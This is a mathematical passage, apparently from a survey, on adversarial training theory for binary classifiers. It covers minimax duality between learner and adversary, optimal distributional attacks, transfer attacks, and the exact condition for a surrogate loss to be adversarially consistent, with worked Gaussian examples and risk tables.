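where P₀′ and P₁′ range over the W∞ balls and η′ is the probability of label +1 after the move. With ε = 0 the adversary has only one option, and the equation reduces to the classical formula for the minimum surrogate risk. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that some function f* attains the left side and some attack (P₀*, P₁*) attains the right side.

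The last part of the result is a test for optimality called complementary slackness, after the equations that link the solutions of an optimization problem and its dual. A function f* and an attack (P₀*, P₁*) are both optimal if and only if two conditions hold.

1. The attack does as much damage to f* as any attack could:
∫ φ(f*) dP₁* = ∫ sup φ(f*(x′)) dP₁ and ∫ φ(−f*) dP₀* = ∫ sup φ(−f*(x′)) dP₀, with both suprema over the ε-ball around x.

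2. The function minimizes the conditional risk almost everywhere on the displaced data:
η*φ(f*) + (1 − η*)φ(−f*) = C*_φ(η*), where η* is the probability of label +1 there.

Each condition makes one player's choice a best response to the other's, so together they describe a saddle point. Both conditions hold for any optimal function paired with any optimal attack, even if there are several of each.

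### How the proof works

Weak duality shows that the adversary can't gain by moving first. The hard part is proving that there is no duality gap. Minimax theorems usually require a payoff that is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. The adversary's objective, ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′), is concave in the attack, but the learner's risk is not convex in f if φ is not convex.

Frank and Niles-Weed therefore begin with an easier problem for the learner. In the original problem, one function f determines two losses at each point, φ(f) for positive examples and φ(−f) for negative ones. In the easier problem, the learner chooses these as two separate non-negative functions h₁ and h₀, subject only to

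ηh₁(x) + (1 − η)h₀(x) ≥ C*_φ(η) for every x and every η from 0 to 1.

The learner minimizes

Θ(h₀, h₁) = ∫ sup h₁(x′) dP₁ + ∫ sup h₀(x′) dP₀.

This problem is convex even when φ is not convex. Every score function yields a permitted pair, so the minimum of Θ is at most the minimum of R^ε_φ.

It might be strictly lower, because some permitted pairs come from no score. For the ρ-margin loss, h₁ = h₀ = 1/2 satisfies the constraint, but a score whose loss is 1/2 on one label has a loss of 1 on the other. (A learner who tossed a coin between the scores ρ and −ρ would have an expected loss of 1/2 on both, so the easier problem is at least as generous as allowing randomized classifiers.)

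Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, a standard theorem of convex analysis, turns the minimum of Θ into a maximum over pairs of measures P₀′, P₁′. The quantity being maximized is the difference of two terms.

The reward is the smallest value of ∫ h₁ dP₁′ + ∫ h₀ dP₀′ over all permitted h₁ and h₀. The constraint holds for every η, including η′, so this value can't fall below ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′). It equals this integral by a short approximation argument.

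The penalty is the largest value of

∫ h₁ dP₁′ + ∫ h₀ dP₀′ − Θ(h₀, h₁)

over all continuous h₁ and h₀, permitted or not. If the measures lie in the W∞ balls, moving the mass can't bring the average of a function above the average of its suprema over the ε-balls. The difference is then at most 0, and it is 0 when both functions are zero. If either measure lies outside its ball, some function makes the difference positive, and multiplying that function by a large constant makes the difference as large as one likes. The penalty is therefore 0 for attacks within the budget and infinite for all others.

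By Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, the minimum of Θ equals the largest value of ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′) over the W∞ balls, and some pair of measures attains this value. That pair gives an optimal attack. The argument applies directly only to data in a bounded region. For unbounded data, Frank and Niles-Weed restrict the data to a ball of radius n, apply the result and let n grow.

### Returning to a single score function

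It remains to show that some optimal pair h₁, h₀ comes from a score function. Frank and Niles-Weed first do this for the exponential loss ψ(α) = e^(−α), whose minimal conditional risk is 2√(η(1 − η)). This curve has exactly one tangent at every η strictly between 0 and 1. As a result, only one permitted pair of values makes the constraint an equality at a given η:

h₁ = √((1 − η)/η) and h₀ = √(η/(1 − η)).

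These are the exponential losses of the best score ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) on the two labels, so the values come from a score after all. Using this fact, Frank and Niles-Weed show that a sequence of nearly optimal pairs has a subsequence that leads to an exactly optimal one. They then lower h₀ at every point as far as the constraint allows. Afterwards the constraint is an equality at every x for some value of η, which they call η̂(x). It can be read off from h₀:

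η̂ = h₀² / (1 + h₀²).

On the displaced data, η̂ equals η*, the probability of label +1 after the optimal attack. The data determine η* only where the attack puts some mass, but η̂ is defined throughout the ε-neighbourhood of the data. The proof needs η̂ at the remaining points because the adversary could have moved inputs to them, and a careless choice of scores there would give it a better attack.

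The last step extends the solution from the exponential loss to any other loss. For the exponential loss, the first slackness condition implies that the attack moves each positive example to a point in its ball where η̂ is lowest and each negative example to a point where η̂ is highest. This description depends only on the order of the values of η̂, not on the formula for the loss.

For another loss φ, let α_φ(η) be the smallest score that minimizes the conditional risk C_φ(η, α). It never decreases as η grows. The function

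f*(x) = α_φ(η̂(x))

therefore has its lowest score in each ball where η̂ is lowest, and its highest where η̂ is highest. The attack found for the exponential loss is thus also a strongest attack on f*, which is the first condition. The second holds by the definition of α_φ. The pair φ(f*), φ(−f*) is then optimal in the easier problem, so the minimum of R^ε_φ equals the minimum of Θ and there is no gap.

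### One attack for every loss

Besides duality, the proof shows that a single attack, which depends on the data and ε but not on the loss, maximizes ∫ C*_φ(η′) d(P₀′ + P₁′) for every φ that satisfies the assumptions. The ρ-margin loss has the same C*_φ as the zero-one loss, so this attack is also optimal for the zero-one loss.

The converse fails, so an attack tuned to the zero-one loss may be weak against a surrogate. Suppose all the data sit at one input, where 70% of the labels are positive. The adversary can leave the data in place or move half of the positive examples to another point. If it moves them, the original input has 35% of the data with positive labels and 30% with negative labels, and the new point has the other 35%, all positive. In both cases the best classifier predicts positive everywhere and errs on 30% of the data, so both attacks are optimal for the zero-one loss. Under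 the logistic loss, however, the minimum risk is 0.611 if the data stay in place and only 0.449 if the adversary moves the examples. An attack that is optimal for the exponential loss is optimal for all the other losses.

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, independently proved that an optimal score function exists, by a different route. They consider convex losses with a continuous derivative and inputs in a bounded region, but their perturbation sets need not be balls. They write the surrogate risk as a sum of classification risks over all possible cut-offs t:

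R^ε_φ(f) = ∫ R_t(f − t) dt,

where R_t is an adversarial classification risk in which an error on a positive example costs −φ′(t) and an error on a negative example costs −φ′(−t). Earlier work had shown that an optimal classifier exists for the zero-one loss, and Li and Telgarsky assemble the optimal classifiers for all the cut-offs into one score function. Convexity helps here. As t rises, errors on positive examples become cheaper and errors on negative ones dearer, so the region that the learner labels +1 can shrink steadily.

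They also show that thresholding any optimal score function at t gives an optimal classifier for the costs at t. The two costs are equal at t = 0, so an exact minimizer of the adversarial logistic risk, for example, also minimizes the adversarial classification risk. This fits the earlier finding that convex losses fail for minimizing sequences, not for exact minimizers.

### The adversary as an entropy maximizer

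For the logistic loss, the adversary's side of the game has a direct interpretation. C*_φ(η) is the entropy of a label that is +1 with probability η, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Averaged over the displaced inputs X′, it becomes the conditional entropy H(Y | X′), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains for someone who knows the displaced input. Strong duality then reads

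lowest adversarial logistic risk = largest H(Y | X′) that the adversary can achieve.

The adversary never changes a label, so the entropy H(Y) is fixed. Maximizing H(Y | X′) is therefore the same as minimizing the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y | X′), the amount of information the input carries about the label. In the two-input example with ε = 0.6, the clean input determines the label. After the adversary moves both inputs to 0.5, the input carries no information about the label, and the risk is the full ln 2.

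The entropy also explains the example with 70% positive labels. When the adversary moves half of the positive examples to a new point, every input there is positive. This reduces uncertainty about the labels, so the logistic risk falls even though the number of errors stays the same.

Under other losses, the adversary maximizes other measures of overlap between the displaced classes. Under the hinge loss, it maximizes twice the error rate of the best classifier. Under the exponential loss, it maximizes 2∫√(p₁′p₀′), where p₁′ and p₀′ are the displaced densities, each weighted by its class's share of the data. The result on loss-independent attacks implies that a single attack maximizes all of these measures.

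### A saddle point for two Gaussians

Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the input x is normally distributed with standard deviation 2 and mean +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Without an adversary, the score that minimizes the expected logistic loss is the log-odds of the label, x/2. The best classifier predicts the sign of x and errs with probability 0.309.

Now let ε = 0.5. The candidate attack shifts every positive example down by 0.5 and every negative example up by 0.5, so the class means become +0.5 and −0.5. The candidate score is f*(x) = x/4. Both slackness conditions are easy to check.

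The attack is a best response because f* increases with x. The lowest score within 0.5 of a positive example is at x − 0.5, and the highest score within 0.5 of a negative example is at x + 0.5.

The score is a best response because it equals the log-odds on the displaced data. For two normal distributions with means ±m and standard deviation s, the log-odds are 2mx/s². With m = 0.5 and s = 2, they equal x/4.

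The value of the game is therefore the logistic risk of x/4 on the displaced data, about 0.663. Each player does worse by deviating alone. If the adversary leaves the data in place, the risk of x/4 falls to 0.606. If the learner keeps the original score x/2 and the adversary attacks, the risk rises to 0.688.

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation reduces the mutual information between input and label from 0.111 nats to 0.030, a loss of almost three quarters. The best classifier's error rises to 0.401, which agrees with ½(1 − D) for these distributions.

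In this example η̂(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/4)), and α_φ(η̂) gives an optimal score for every loss. The table compares the lowest risks with and without the adversary.

| Loss | Lowest risk, no adversary | Value of the game, ε = 0.5 | An optimal score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.309 | 0.401 | any with the sign of x |
| ρ-margin | 0.309 | 0.401 | ρ if x > 0, otherwise −ρ |
| Hinge | 0.617 | 0.803 | 1 if x > 0, otherwise −1 |
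| Logistic | 0.582 | 0.663 | x/4 |
| Exponential | 0.882 | 0.969 | x/8 |

Because the example is symmetric, the decision boundary stays at zero in every row. The scores x/2 and x/4 therefore give the same predictions, and both have an adversarial classification risk of 0.401. The attack only makes the original score overconfident, so the learner halves it.

At ε = 1 the adversary can shift both means to 0. The shifted classes are then identical, η̂ is 1/2 everywhere, and the best logistic score is zero at every input. The value of the game reaches ln 2 under the logistic loss and 1/2 under the zero-one loss, and a larger budget raises neither value. With ε = 1.5, an adversary who moves first should still shift by exactly 1, because a shift of 1.5 would move the classes past each other. A learner who knew the classes had crossed could reverse the predictions and err only 40.1% of the time.

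The logistic loss has a saddle point at ε = 1, but minimizing it no longer guarantees few errors. As in the earlier counterexamples, functions with shrinking oscillations around zero, such as sin(πx)/n, bring the adversarial logistic risk toward its optimum of ln 2 while their adversarial classification risk stays at 1. A saddle point does not rule out such sequences for every loss. In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed used the slackness conditions to determine which losses rule them out.

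### Transfer attacks

An adversarial example computed for one neural network often fools another network trained for the same task. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that their theorem helps explain these transfer attacks. An optimal attack is a strongest attack on every minimizer of the adversarial surrogate risk, so it depends on the data rather than the particular model. They expect such an attack to also work against a network whose risk is close to the minimum.

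For the surrogate loss, this expectation follows from the saddle point. Write V for the value of the game, P* for an optimal attack and g for a network whose adversarial surrogate risk is within δ of the minimum. Then

V ≤ L(g, P*) ≤ R^ε_φ(g) ≤ V + δ.

The attack P* does not depend on g, yet it comes within δ of the strongest attack on g. The first inequality holds for every function, and its counterpart for the zero-one loss holds for every classifier. In the Gaussian example, shifting each class inward by 0.5 gives every classifier an error rate of at least 40.1%.

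This is weaker than the transfer that experimenters observe. It concerns averages over the data, so a particular perturbed example need not fool every model. For example, a classifier that always predicts +1 makes no mistakes on positive examples. It also concerns attacks that are optimal for the distribution, whereas experimenters compute theirs from one network. If that network was not adversarially trained, δ may be large, and P* may then be far from the strongest attack on it.

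Frank and Niles-Weed leave open how to compute P*. They report that if the classes have densities and the ε-ball has no flat sides, as with Euclidean distance, an optimal attack can send each input to a single new position, which varies continuously with the input almost everywhere. They leave open whether such an attack exists for the maximum norm, which limits the change to each coordinate separately and is common in experiments.

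### Updating classifier and attack together

Standard adversarial training computes a new attack from scratch before each small adjustment of the classifier, and computing the attack takes most of the computation. Algorithms for finite-dimensional minimax problems usually alternate between small steps for the two players. Frank and Niles-Weed argue that robust training could do the same, and cite several papers that take this approach. Their theorem supports this idea by showing that the surrogate game has a saddle point for such an algorithm to find.

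The Gaussian data with ε = 1.5 show why step size matters. Suppose each player computes a complete best response to the other's last move.

1. Against any increasing linear score, the adversary shifts the positive mean to −0.5 and the negative mean to +0.5.
2. The learner's best score on these data is −x/4.
3. The adversary reverses direction and shifts the means to +2.5 and −2.5.
4. The learner's best score is now 1.25x, which is increasing, so the players return to step 1.

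The learner and the adversary never reach the saddle point, where the score is zero and the shift is 1. In a restricted version of the game, the learner adjusts only the slope of a linear score and the adversary adjusts only the size of the shift. If they start near the saddle point and take small simultaneous gradient steps, a linear approximation shows that they converge to it.

This calculation depends on having only two parameters and a favourable starting point. The minimax theorem provides no algorithm or rate of convergence, and in other games simultaneous gradient steps can circle a saddle point indefinitely.

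### Finite networks and finite samples

Strong duality relies on the learner being free to use any function. With a restricted class, the player who moves second can regain an advantage. For example, with the earlier inputs 0 and 1 and ε = 0.6, suppose the learner has only two classifiers: one that predicts +1 to the left of 0.5 and −1 elsewhere, and one that always predicts the opposite. If the learner moves first, the adversary can make either classifier wrong on both inputs, so the risk is 1. If the adversary moves first, the two classifiers' error rates add up to 1 however the inputs were moved, so the learner can choose one with an error rate of at most 1/2. Adding a constant classifier to the class would close the gap.

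Neural networks with a fixed architecture also form a restricted class, though a much richer one. Li and Telgarsky show that, for the convex losses they consider, continuous functions can come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial risk of any measurable function. Large enough networks can approximate continuous functions, so in principle they can approach the value of the game, though the size required depends on the data.

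Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem does not require densities, so it applies directly to a training set. But if all training examples with opposite labels are more than 2ε apart, the game on the training set has value 0, no matter how much the classes overlap in the population. A saddle point of that game may then provide little information about new data.

Li and Telgarsky prove a guarantee for training itself, under idealized conditions. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the adversarial logistic risk. Training stops early enough that the weights stay close to their random starting values, where the network behaves almost like a linear model. With n training examples, about √n hidden units, n steps and suitable step sizes, the adversarial logistic risk on new data converges to the lowest risk of any measurable function as n grows.

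The guarantee assumes an optimal attack at every step, and Li and Telgarsky know of no efficient way to compute one. Practitioners use approximate methods such as projected gradient descent, and Li and Telgarsky leave open whether the guarantee still holds for these. The guarantee also covers only the logistic risk, not classification errors. To keep errors low as well, Li and Telgarsky let the learner choose the cut-off between the two predictions instead of fixing it at zero. For example, if a function's scores are ±1/n, a cut-off of −1 makes every prediction positive, which lowers the adversarial classification risk from 1 to 1/2 when the labels are equally common.

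## 2023: the exact condition for a loss to be consistent on every distribution

Li and Telgarsky kept the logistic loss and moved the cut-off between the two predictions. The alternative is to keep the cut-off at zero and change the loss. In 2023, Frank and Niles-Weed determined exactly which losses make this work. Let φ be continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and let φ(α) tend to 0 as α grows. Then, for any budget ε > 0,

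φ is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

Meunier and colleagues had found the same inequality when studying calibration. For losses of this kind, adversarial calibration therefore implies consistency.

Written out, the condition asks for some α > 0 with

φ(0) − φ(α) > φ(−α) − φ(0).

The left side is the decrease in loss when the margin rises from 0 to α, and the right side is the increase in loss when the margin falls from 0 to −α. If the two labels are equally likely, a score of α or −α gives each of these margins with probability 1/2. The condition therefore holds exactly when such a score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero.

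Every adversarially consistent loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. According to the criterion in Frank's 2025 paper, a loss is consistent without an adversary if and only if C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. With an adversary, the inequality must also hold at η = 1/2. Checking that one point is enough, since C*_φ(η) never exceeds C*_φ(1/2).

### Which losses meet the condition

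All six losses in the table are consistent without an adversary.

| Loss | φ(0) | C*_φ(1/2) | Adversarially consistent for every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| ρ-margin, any ρ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |

The first three losses fail because they are convex. For a convex φ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0), so C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0). The unshifted sigmoid fails because this average is 1/2 at every score α.

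A "no" in the table means that the loss is not consistent on at least one distribution. Frank stressed in 2024 that the theorem does not rule out consistency on particular distributions, and described the known counterexample as atypical.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) made an earlier attempt at the theorem in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, considering only distributions with densities. They concluded that every loss that is consistent without an adversary remains consistent with one on these distributions, and gave the unshifted sigmoid as an example. This can't be right, because the two uniform classes in the ±1/n counterexample have densities, and neither the sigmoid nor the logistic loss is consistent on them. They withdrew the paper in May 2023, citing an error in its main theorem. The later theorem requires the strict inequality but not densities.

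### Splitting the excess risk

Let f₁, f₂, … be functions whose adversarial surrogate risk tends to its minimum V, and let P* = (P₀*, P₁*) be an optimal attack for φ, which exists by the minimax theorem for surrogate losses. That theorem allows infinite scores, but a training algorithm produces finite ones. Frank and Niles-Weed show that the lowest risk is the same when scores must be finite, by truncating a function at ±N and letting N grow.

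As in the argument about transfer attacks,

V ≤ L(f_n, P*) ≤ R^ε_φ(f_n).

The excess risk e_n = R^ε_φ(f_n) − V is therefore the sum of two non-negative parts:

- the learner's shortfall, A_n = L(f_n, P*) − V, which measures how far f_n is from a best response to the attack;
- the adversary's shortfall, B_n = R^ε_φ(f_n) − L(f_n, P*), which measures how far the attack is from a best response to f_n.

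Since e_n tends to 0, both shortfalls do too. In the limit, f_n and P* are best responses to each other under the surrogate loss. This is approximate complementary slackness, and it applies to sequences as well as to exact minimizers.

The proof has to establish the same thing for classification errors. Let A′_n be the error rate of f_n on the displaced data minus the lowest error rate that any classifier achieves there. Let B′_n be the share of missed errors, meaning examples on which the adversary could make f_n err but P* does not. Then

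R^ε(f_n) = (lowest error rate on the displaced data) + A′_n + B′_n.

By weak duality, the term in brackets is at most the lowest adversarial classification risk. The excess adversarial classification risk of f_n is therefore at most A′_n + B′_n, and it remains to show that both tend to 0.

This is straightforward for A′_n. The displaced data form an ordinary classification problem, and because A_n tends to 0, the ordinary surrogate risk of f_n on these data tends to its minimum. A loss that meets the condition is consistent in the ordinary sense, so the error rate of f_n on the displaced data also tends to its minimum.

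The difficulty is in B′_n, because the zero-one loss jumps at zero but φ is continuous there. Suppose f_n has a score of 0.001 at the point to which P* moves a positive example and −0.001 elsewhere in the ball. The attack then fails to produce an error, even though the surrogate loss at that point is almost as large as elsewhere in the ball. B′_n could therefore be large even when B_n is small.

### Keeping the scores away from zero

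The strict inequality excludes this possibility because it makes scores near zero incur a higher loss than the best scores. Bao and colleagues, in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, and later Meunier and colleagues had suspected that this property was decisive. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the inequality holds exactly when the best scores for all values of η are at least some fixed distance from zero. For the ρ-margin loss that distance is ρ, and for the shifted sigmoid the best scores are infinite.

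Near-minimizers need a slightly stronger statement. Frank and Niles-Weed derive it from a compactness argument, but it also follows from an explicit choice of constants, similar to one in Frank's 2025 paper. Let

Δ = φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2),

and choose c > 0 so that φ(c) lies halfway between φ(0) and C*_φ(1/2). Such a c exists because φ falls continuously from φ(0) to 0. If a score α lies between −c and c, then φ(α) and φ(−α) are both at least φ(c). Hence, for every η,

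C_φ(η, α) ≥ φ(c) = C*_φ(1/2) + Δ/2 ≥ C*_φ(η) + Δ/2.

Each unit of displaced mass with a score in this range thus adds at least Δ/2 to the learner's shortfall, so the share of such mass is at most 2A_n/Δ, which tends to 0.

For the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, for example, Δ = 0.5 and c = 0.25, so a function with excess risk 0.01 can give scores between −0.25 and 0.25 to at most 4% of the displaced data. For the sigmoid shifted by 1, Δ is 0.231 and c is about 0.53, so a function with the same excess risk can give scores between −0.53 and 0.53 to at most 8.7% of the displaced data.

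### Why the jump does no harm

Suppose the attack moves a positive example from x to x′ but misses an error elsewhere in the ball around x. Then f_n(x′) is positive, but some other point in the ball has a score of zero or less, so the worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0).

If f_n(x′) is greater than c, the loss at x′ is at most φ(c) = φ(0) − Δ/2. The attack then falls short of the worst loss by at least Δ/2 on this example. Its total shortfall is B_n, so the share of such examples is at most 2B_n/Δ.

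If f_n(x′) is between 0 and c, the example belongs to the displaced mass with scores near zero, whose share is at most 2A_n/Δ. The same reasoning covers negative examples, with the signs reversed. Altogether,

B′_n ≤ 2(A_n + B_n)/Δ = 2e_n/Δ,

and this tends to 0 with the excess surrogate risk, which completes the proof that the condition is sufficient. (Frank's 2025 paper refines this kind of accounting into explicit bounds on the excess error.) The converse is the ±1/n counterexample, which works for every continuous loss with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0).

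The minimax theorems are the only part of the argument that depends on the shape of the ε-ball. Frank and Niles-Weed note that the argument therefore extends to any perturbation sets for which similar theorems hold.

### Where the argument breaks down for the logistic loss

The logistic loss satisfies the assumptions of the minimax theorem, so the excess risk splits into the same two shortfalls, and both tend to 0. The loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense, so A′_n tends to 0. The proof works without change up to this point.

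The argument fails for the logistic loss at the step that keeps the scores away from zero, because Δ = 0 and no suitable c exists. When the two classes are equally likely, a score of 0.1 gives an expected loss only 0.00125 above the minimum, which is reached at zero, and smaller scores come even closer. A sequence of score functions can therefore approach the minimum loss while its scores shrink to zero on all the displaced data.

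The last step then also fails. In the ±1/n counterexample, where leaving every input in place is an optimal attack, the functions f_n have the following shortfalls.

| n | Learner's shortfall, logistic | Adversary's shortfall, logistic | Learner's shortfall, zero-one | Adversary's shortfall, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.00125 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.0000125 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |

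The adversary's logistic shortfall is exactly 1/(2n), the average rise in the loss when the adversary moves inputs to points with the wrong sign. As the scores shrink, moving the inputs affects the surrogate loss less and less, but it always turns the remaining half of the examples into errors.

The table also shows the gap in the withdrawn 2022 proof. Frank and Niles-Weed argued that f_n makes as few errors as possible on the displaced data, and concluded that it minimizes the adversarial classification risk. This conclusion does not follow, because the fourth column can be zero when the fifth is not.

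Under the ρ-margin loss, by contrast, every f_n has an adversarial surrogate risk of 1, because the lowest margin in each ball is negative. The minimum risk is 1/2, so f_n is not a minimizing sequence and is not a counterexample to consistency.

### A bound for the ρ-margin loss

Consistency is a statement about limits. It does not give the adversarial classification risk of a function whose surrogate risk is, say, 0.01 above the minimum. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed answer this question with a separate argument that takes three lines:

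1. The ρ-margin loss is 1 whenever the prediction is wrong and never negative, so R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f) for every f.
2. Its minimal conditional risk is min(η, 1 − η), as for the zero-one loss, so by strong duality inf R^ε_φ = inf R^ε.
3. Subtracting the equal minima from the two sides of the inequality gives

R^ε(f) − inf R^ε ≤ R^ε_φ(f) − inf R^ε_φ.

The excess adversarial error is thus at most the excess surrogate risk, on every distribution and for every ρ. This bound alone proves that the ρ-margin loss is adversarially consistent. Its constant of 1 is the best possible, since the two excesses are equal for any function whose scores are all at least ρ in absolute value.

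The second line does not require a separate minimax theorem for the zero-one loss. Write S for the largest average of min(η′, 1 − η′) that an attack can force. Then

inf R^ε ≤ inf R^ε_φ = S ≤ inf R^ε.

The first inequality follows from line 1, the equality from strong duality for the ρ-margin loss, and the last inequality from weak duality for the zero-one loss. All the quantities are therefore equal. Frank and Niles-Weed use this chain to prove Pydi and Jog's minimax theorem without assuming that the classes have densities.

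The bound can be loose. For the earlier Gaussian data, with class means of ±1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 0.5, the value of the game is 0.401. With ρ = 1, the score f(x) = x has an adversarial ρ-margin risk of 0.500, so the bound allows an excess error of 0.099 even though the classifier is optimal. Multiplying the score by 10 reduces the surrogate risk to 0.411 without changing any predictions.

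The bound implies little about training. As ρ shrinks, the loss approaches the zero-one loss, for which the inequality is trivial. The bound stays equally good, but minimizing the loss becomes as hard as the original problem. Frank and Niles-Weed expect that minimizing the adversarial ρ-margin risk will effectively reduce adversarial errors, but they report no training experiments.

### The price of a consistent loss

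With a convex loss, the adversarial surrogate risk of a linear model is a convex function of the weights, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. An adversarially consistent loss can't be convex, so this guarantee and its computational advantage are lost. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem anyway, and there the size of the gradients is a more serious concern.

Both consistent losses in the table are flat, or nearly flat, on badly misclassified points. At a margin of −5, the sigmoid shifted by 1 has a slope of −0.0025, compared with −0.99 for the logistic loss. The ρ-margin loss has a slope of zero at every negative margin. Gradient descent therefore gets little or no signal from these points.

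Under the ρ-margin loss, the functions f_n from the counterexample have an adversarial surrogate risk of 1, which is twice the minimum. But the worst margin of every example is −1/n, where the loss is flat, so small changes to the scores don't change the risk, and gradient descent that starts at f_n stays there. The ρ-margin loss avoids the statistical failure of the logistic loss, but training on the same data can still end at the same bad classifier because the gradient is zero.

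Flatness is not a logical consequence of the theorem, however. Consider a loss that agrees with the hinge loss for positive margins but has a gentler slope for negative ones:

φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0) for α ≥ 0, and φ(α) = 1 − sα for α < 0, with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

At s = 1 this is the hinge loss, and at s = 0 it is the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1. At an even split the best scores are ±1, and

C*_φ(1/2) = (1 + s)/2.

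The loss is therefore adversarially consistent for every s below 1. With s = 0.1, every misclassified example has a nonzero gradient, one tenth as large as the gradient for a correctly classified example with a margin between 0 and 1.

Increasing s strengthens the gradients but loosens the bound on the share of missed errors. Since Δ = (1 − s)/2, that bound, 2e_n/Δ, equals 4e_n/(1 − s). For an excess surrogate risk of e_n = 0.01, the bound is 4.4% at s = 0.1 and 40% at s = 0.9, and there is no bound at s = 1 because Δ = 0.

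Another way to make a convex loss consistent is to cap it at some level M. At an even split, a very large score then has a conditional risk close to M/2. For the logistic loss, this is below φ(0) = ln 2 exactly when M < 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. At or above that level, the capped loss fails the condition because the conditional risk is at least ln 2 by convexity where the cap has no effect, and at least M/2 ≥ ln 2 where it does.

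If the score is the model's log-odds for the label +1, the logistic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the true label. A cap below the threshold of 2 ln 2 takes effect before p falls to 1/4. Capped cross-entropy is therefore adversarially consistent only if its gradient is zero on every example whose true label has a probability of 25% or less. A cap that affects only extreme losses, which a practitioner might add to limit the influence of outliers, would not be enough.

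### A learner with a limited choice of functions

The theorem assumes that the learner may use any measurable function. Even without an adversary, consistency in this sense can be a poor guide to performance within a restricted class H. According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), Long and Servedio showed experimentally in 2013 that some losses that were consistent when the learner had to choose from H (a property called H-consistency), but not consistent over all functions, performed significantly better than a loss known to be consistent over all functions.

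A learner that minimizes an adversarially consistent loss can select the wrong function. For example, suppose H contains only two functions, f and g, and the learner uses the ρ-margin loss.

- f classifies every point of every ball correctly, but its lowest margin in each ball is only 0.1ρ. Its adversarial surrogate risk is 0.9, and its adversarial classification risk is 0.
- g has margins of at least ρ throughout 80% of the balls and makes an error somewhere in each of the others. Both of its risks are 0.2.

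Minimizing the surrogate risk selects g, although f makes no errors. If the learner could multiply f by 10, the surrogate risk would be 0, and minimization would no longer select g.

The ρ-margin bound limits how much damage such a restriction can do. Let δ be the difference between the lowest adversarial surrogate risk in H and the lowest over all functions. For every function h in H,

R^ε(h) − inf over H of R^ε ≤ R^ε_φ(h) − inf over H of R^ε_φ + δ.

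Frank and Niles-Weed derived this inequality in the withdrawn 2022 paper, but its proof uses only the ρ-margin bound, so the paper's error does not affect it. In the example, δ = 0.2, so g's excess error can be at most 0.2, and it equals 0.2.

A large network may have a small δ, and minimizing the surrogate risk within the class is then nearly as good as the theorem suggests. For a small class, δ can be too large for the inequality to be useful. Frank and Niles-Weed also doubted that much stronger results were possible in general. They pointed to a theorem of Awasthi and colleagues that no continuous surrogate is H-consistent against an adversary for linear functions w·x on the plane with weight vectors of length at most 1. Awasthi and colleagues count a score of zero as an error for both labels.

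## 2022–2023: guarantees for restricted model classes and the losses built from them

A trained network comes from a limited class of functions H, and training stops before the surrogate risk reaches its minimum. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, looked for guarantees that allow for both facts. They call an inequality of the following form an H-consistency bound:

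R^ε(h) − inf_H R^ε ≤ Γ(R^ε_φ(h) − inf_H R^ε_φ) for every h in H.

Here inf_H is the lowest value that functions in H attain or approach, and Γ is a non-decreasing function. If Γ is continuous at 0 and Γ(0) = 0, the bound implies H-consistency. The bound also applies to a function whose surrogate risk is, for example, 0.01 above the best in the class, while the group's 2021 results on calibration for restricted classes gave no information about such a function.

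The bounds they proved contain an extra term, called the minimizability gap, for each of the two losses. How useful the bounds are depends largely on the size of these gaps.

### The minimizability gap

Write C^ε_φ(h, x) for the expected worst-case loss at a single input x, so that R^ε_φ(h) is its average over all inputs. The minimizability gap of φ for the class H is

M_φ(H) = inf_H R^ε_φ − E[inf over h in H of C^ε_φ(h, x)].

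The learner must use one function for all inputs in the first term but may pick a different function from H at each input in the second, so the gap is never negative. M(H), without a subscript, denotes the gap for the zero-one loss.

If H contains all measurable functions, the gap is zero without an adversary but generally positive with one. The adversary does not change the minimum at a single input, so for this class the gap is the amount by which the adversary raises the lowest possible risk. In the earlier Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, the gap is 0.401 − 0.309 = 0.092 for the zero-one loss and 0.663 − 0.582 = 0.081 for the logistic loss.

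*Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) points out that in ordinary classification the gap never exceeds the approximation error, which is the difference between the lowest risk in H and the lowest risk over all functions. This bound can fail under adversarial attack. If H contains all functions, the approximation error is zero, but the gap usually isn't.

A limit on the size of the scores can also create a gap. Take the two inputs 0 and 1 with labels +1 and −1, and let ε = 0.4, so that the adversary can't move them to the same point. Let H contain the linear functions wx + b with |w| ≤ 4 and any b. The function 4(0.5 − x) makes no adversarial errors, and its lowest margin is 0.4 on each input's perturbation interval. For each input separately, a large constant score of the right sign brings the ρ-margin loss to 0, so the gap equals the lowest ρ-margin risk in the class.

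| ρ | Lowest ρ-margin risk in H | Gap | Adversarial classification risk of the minimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

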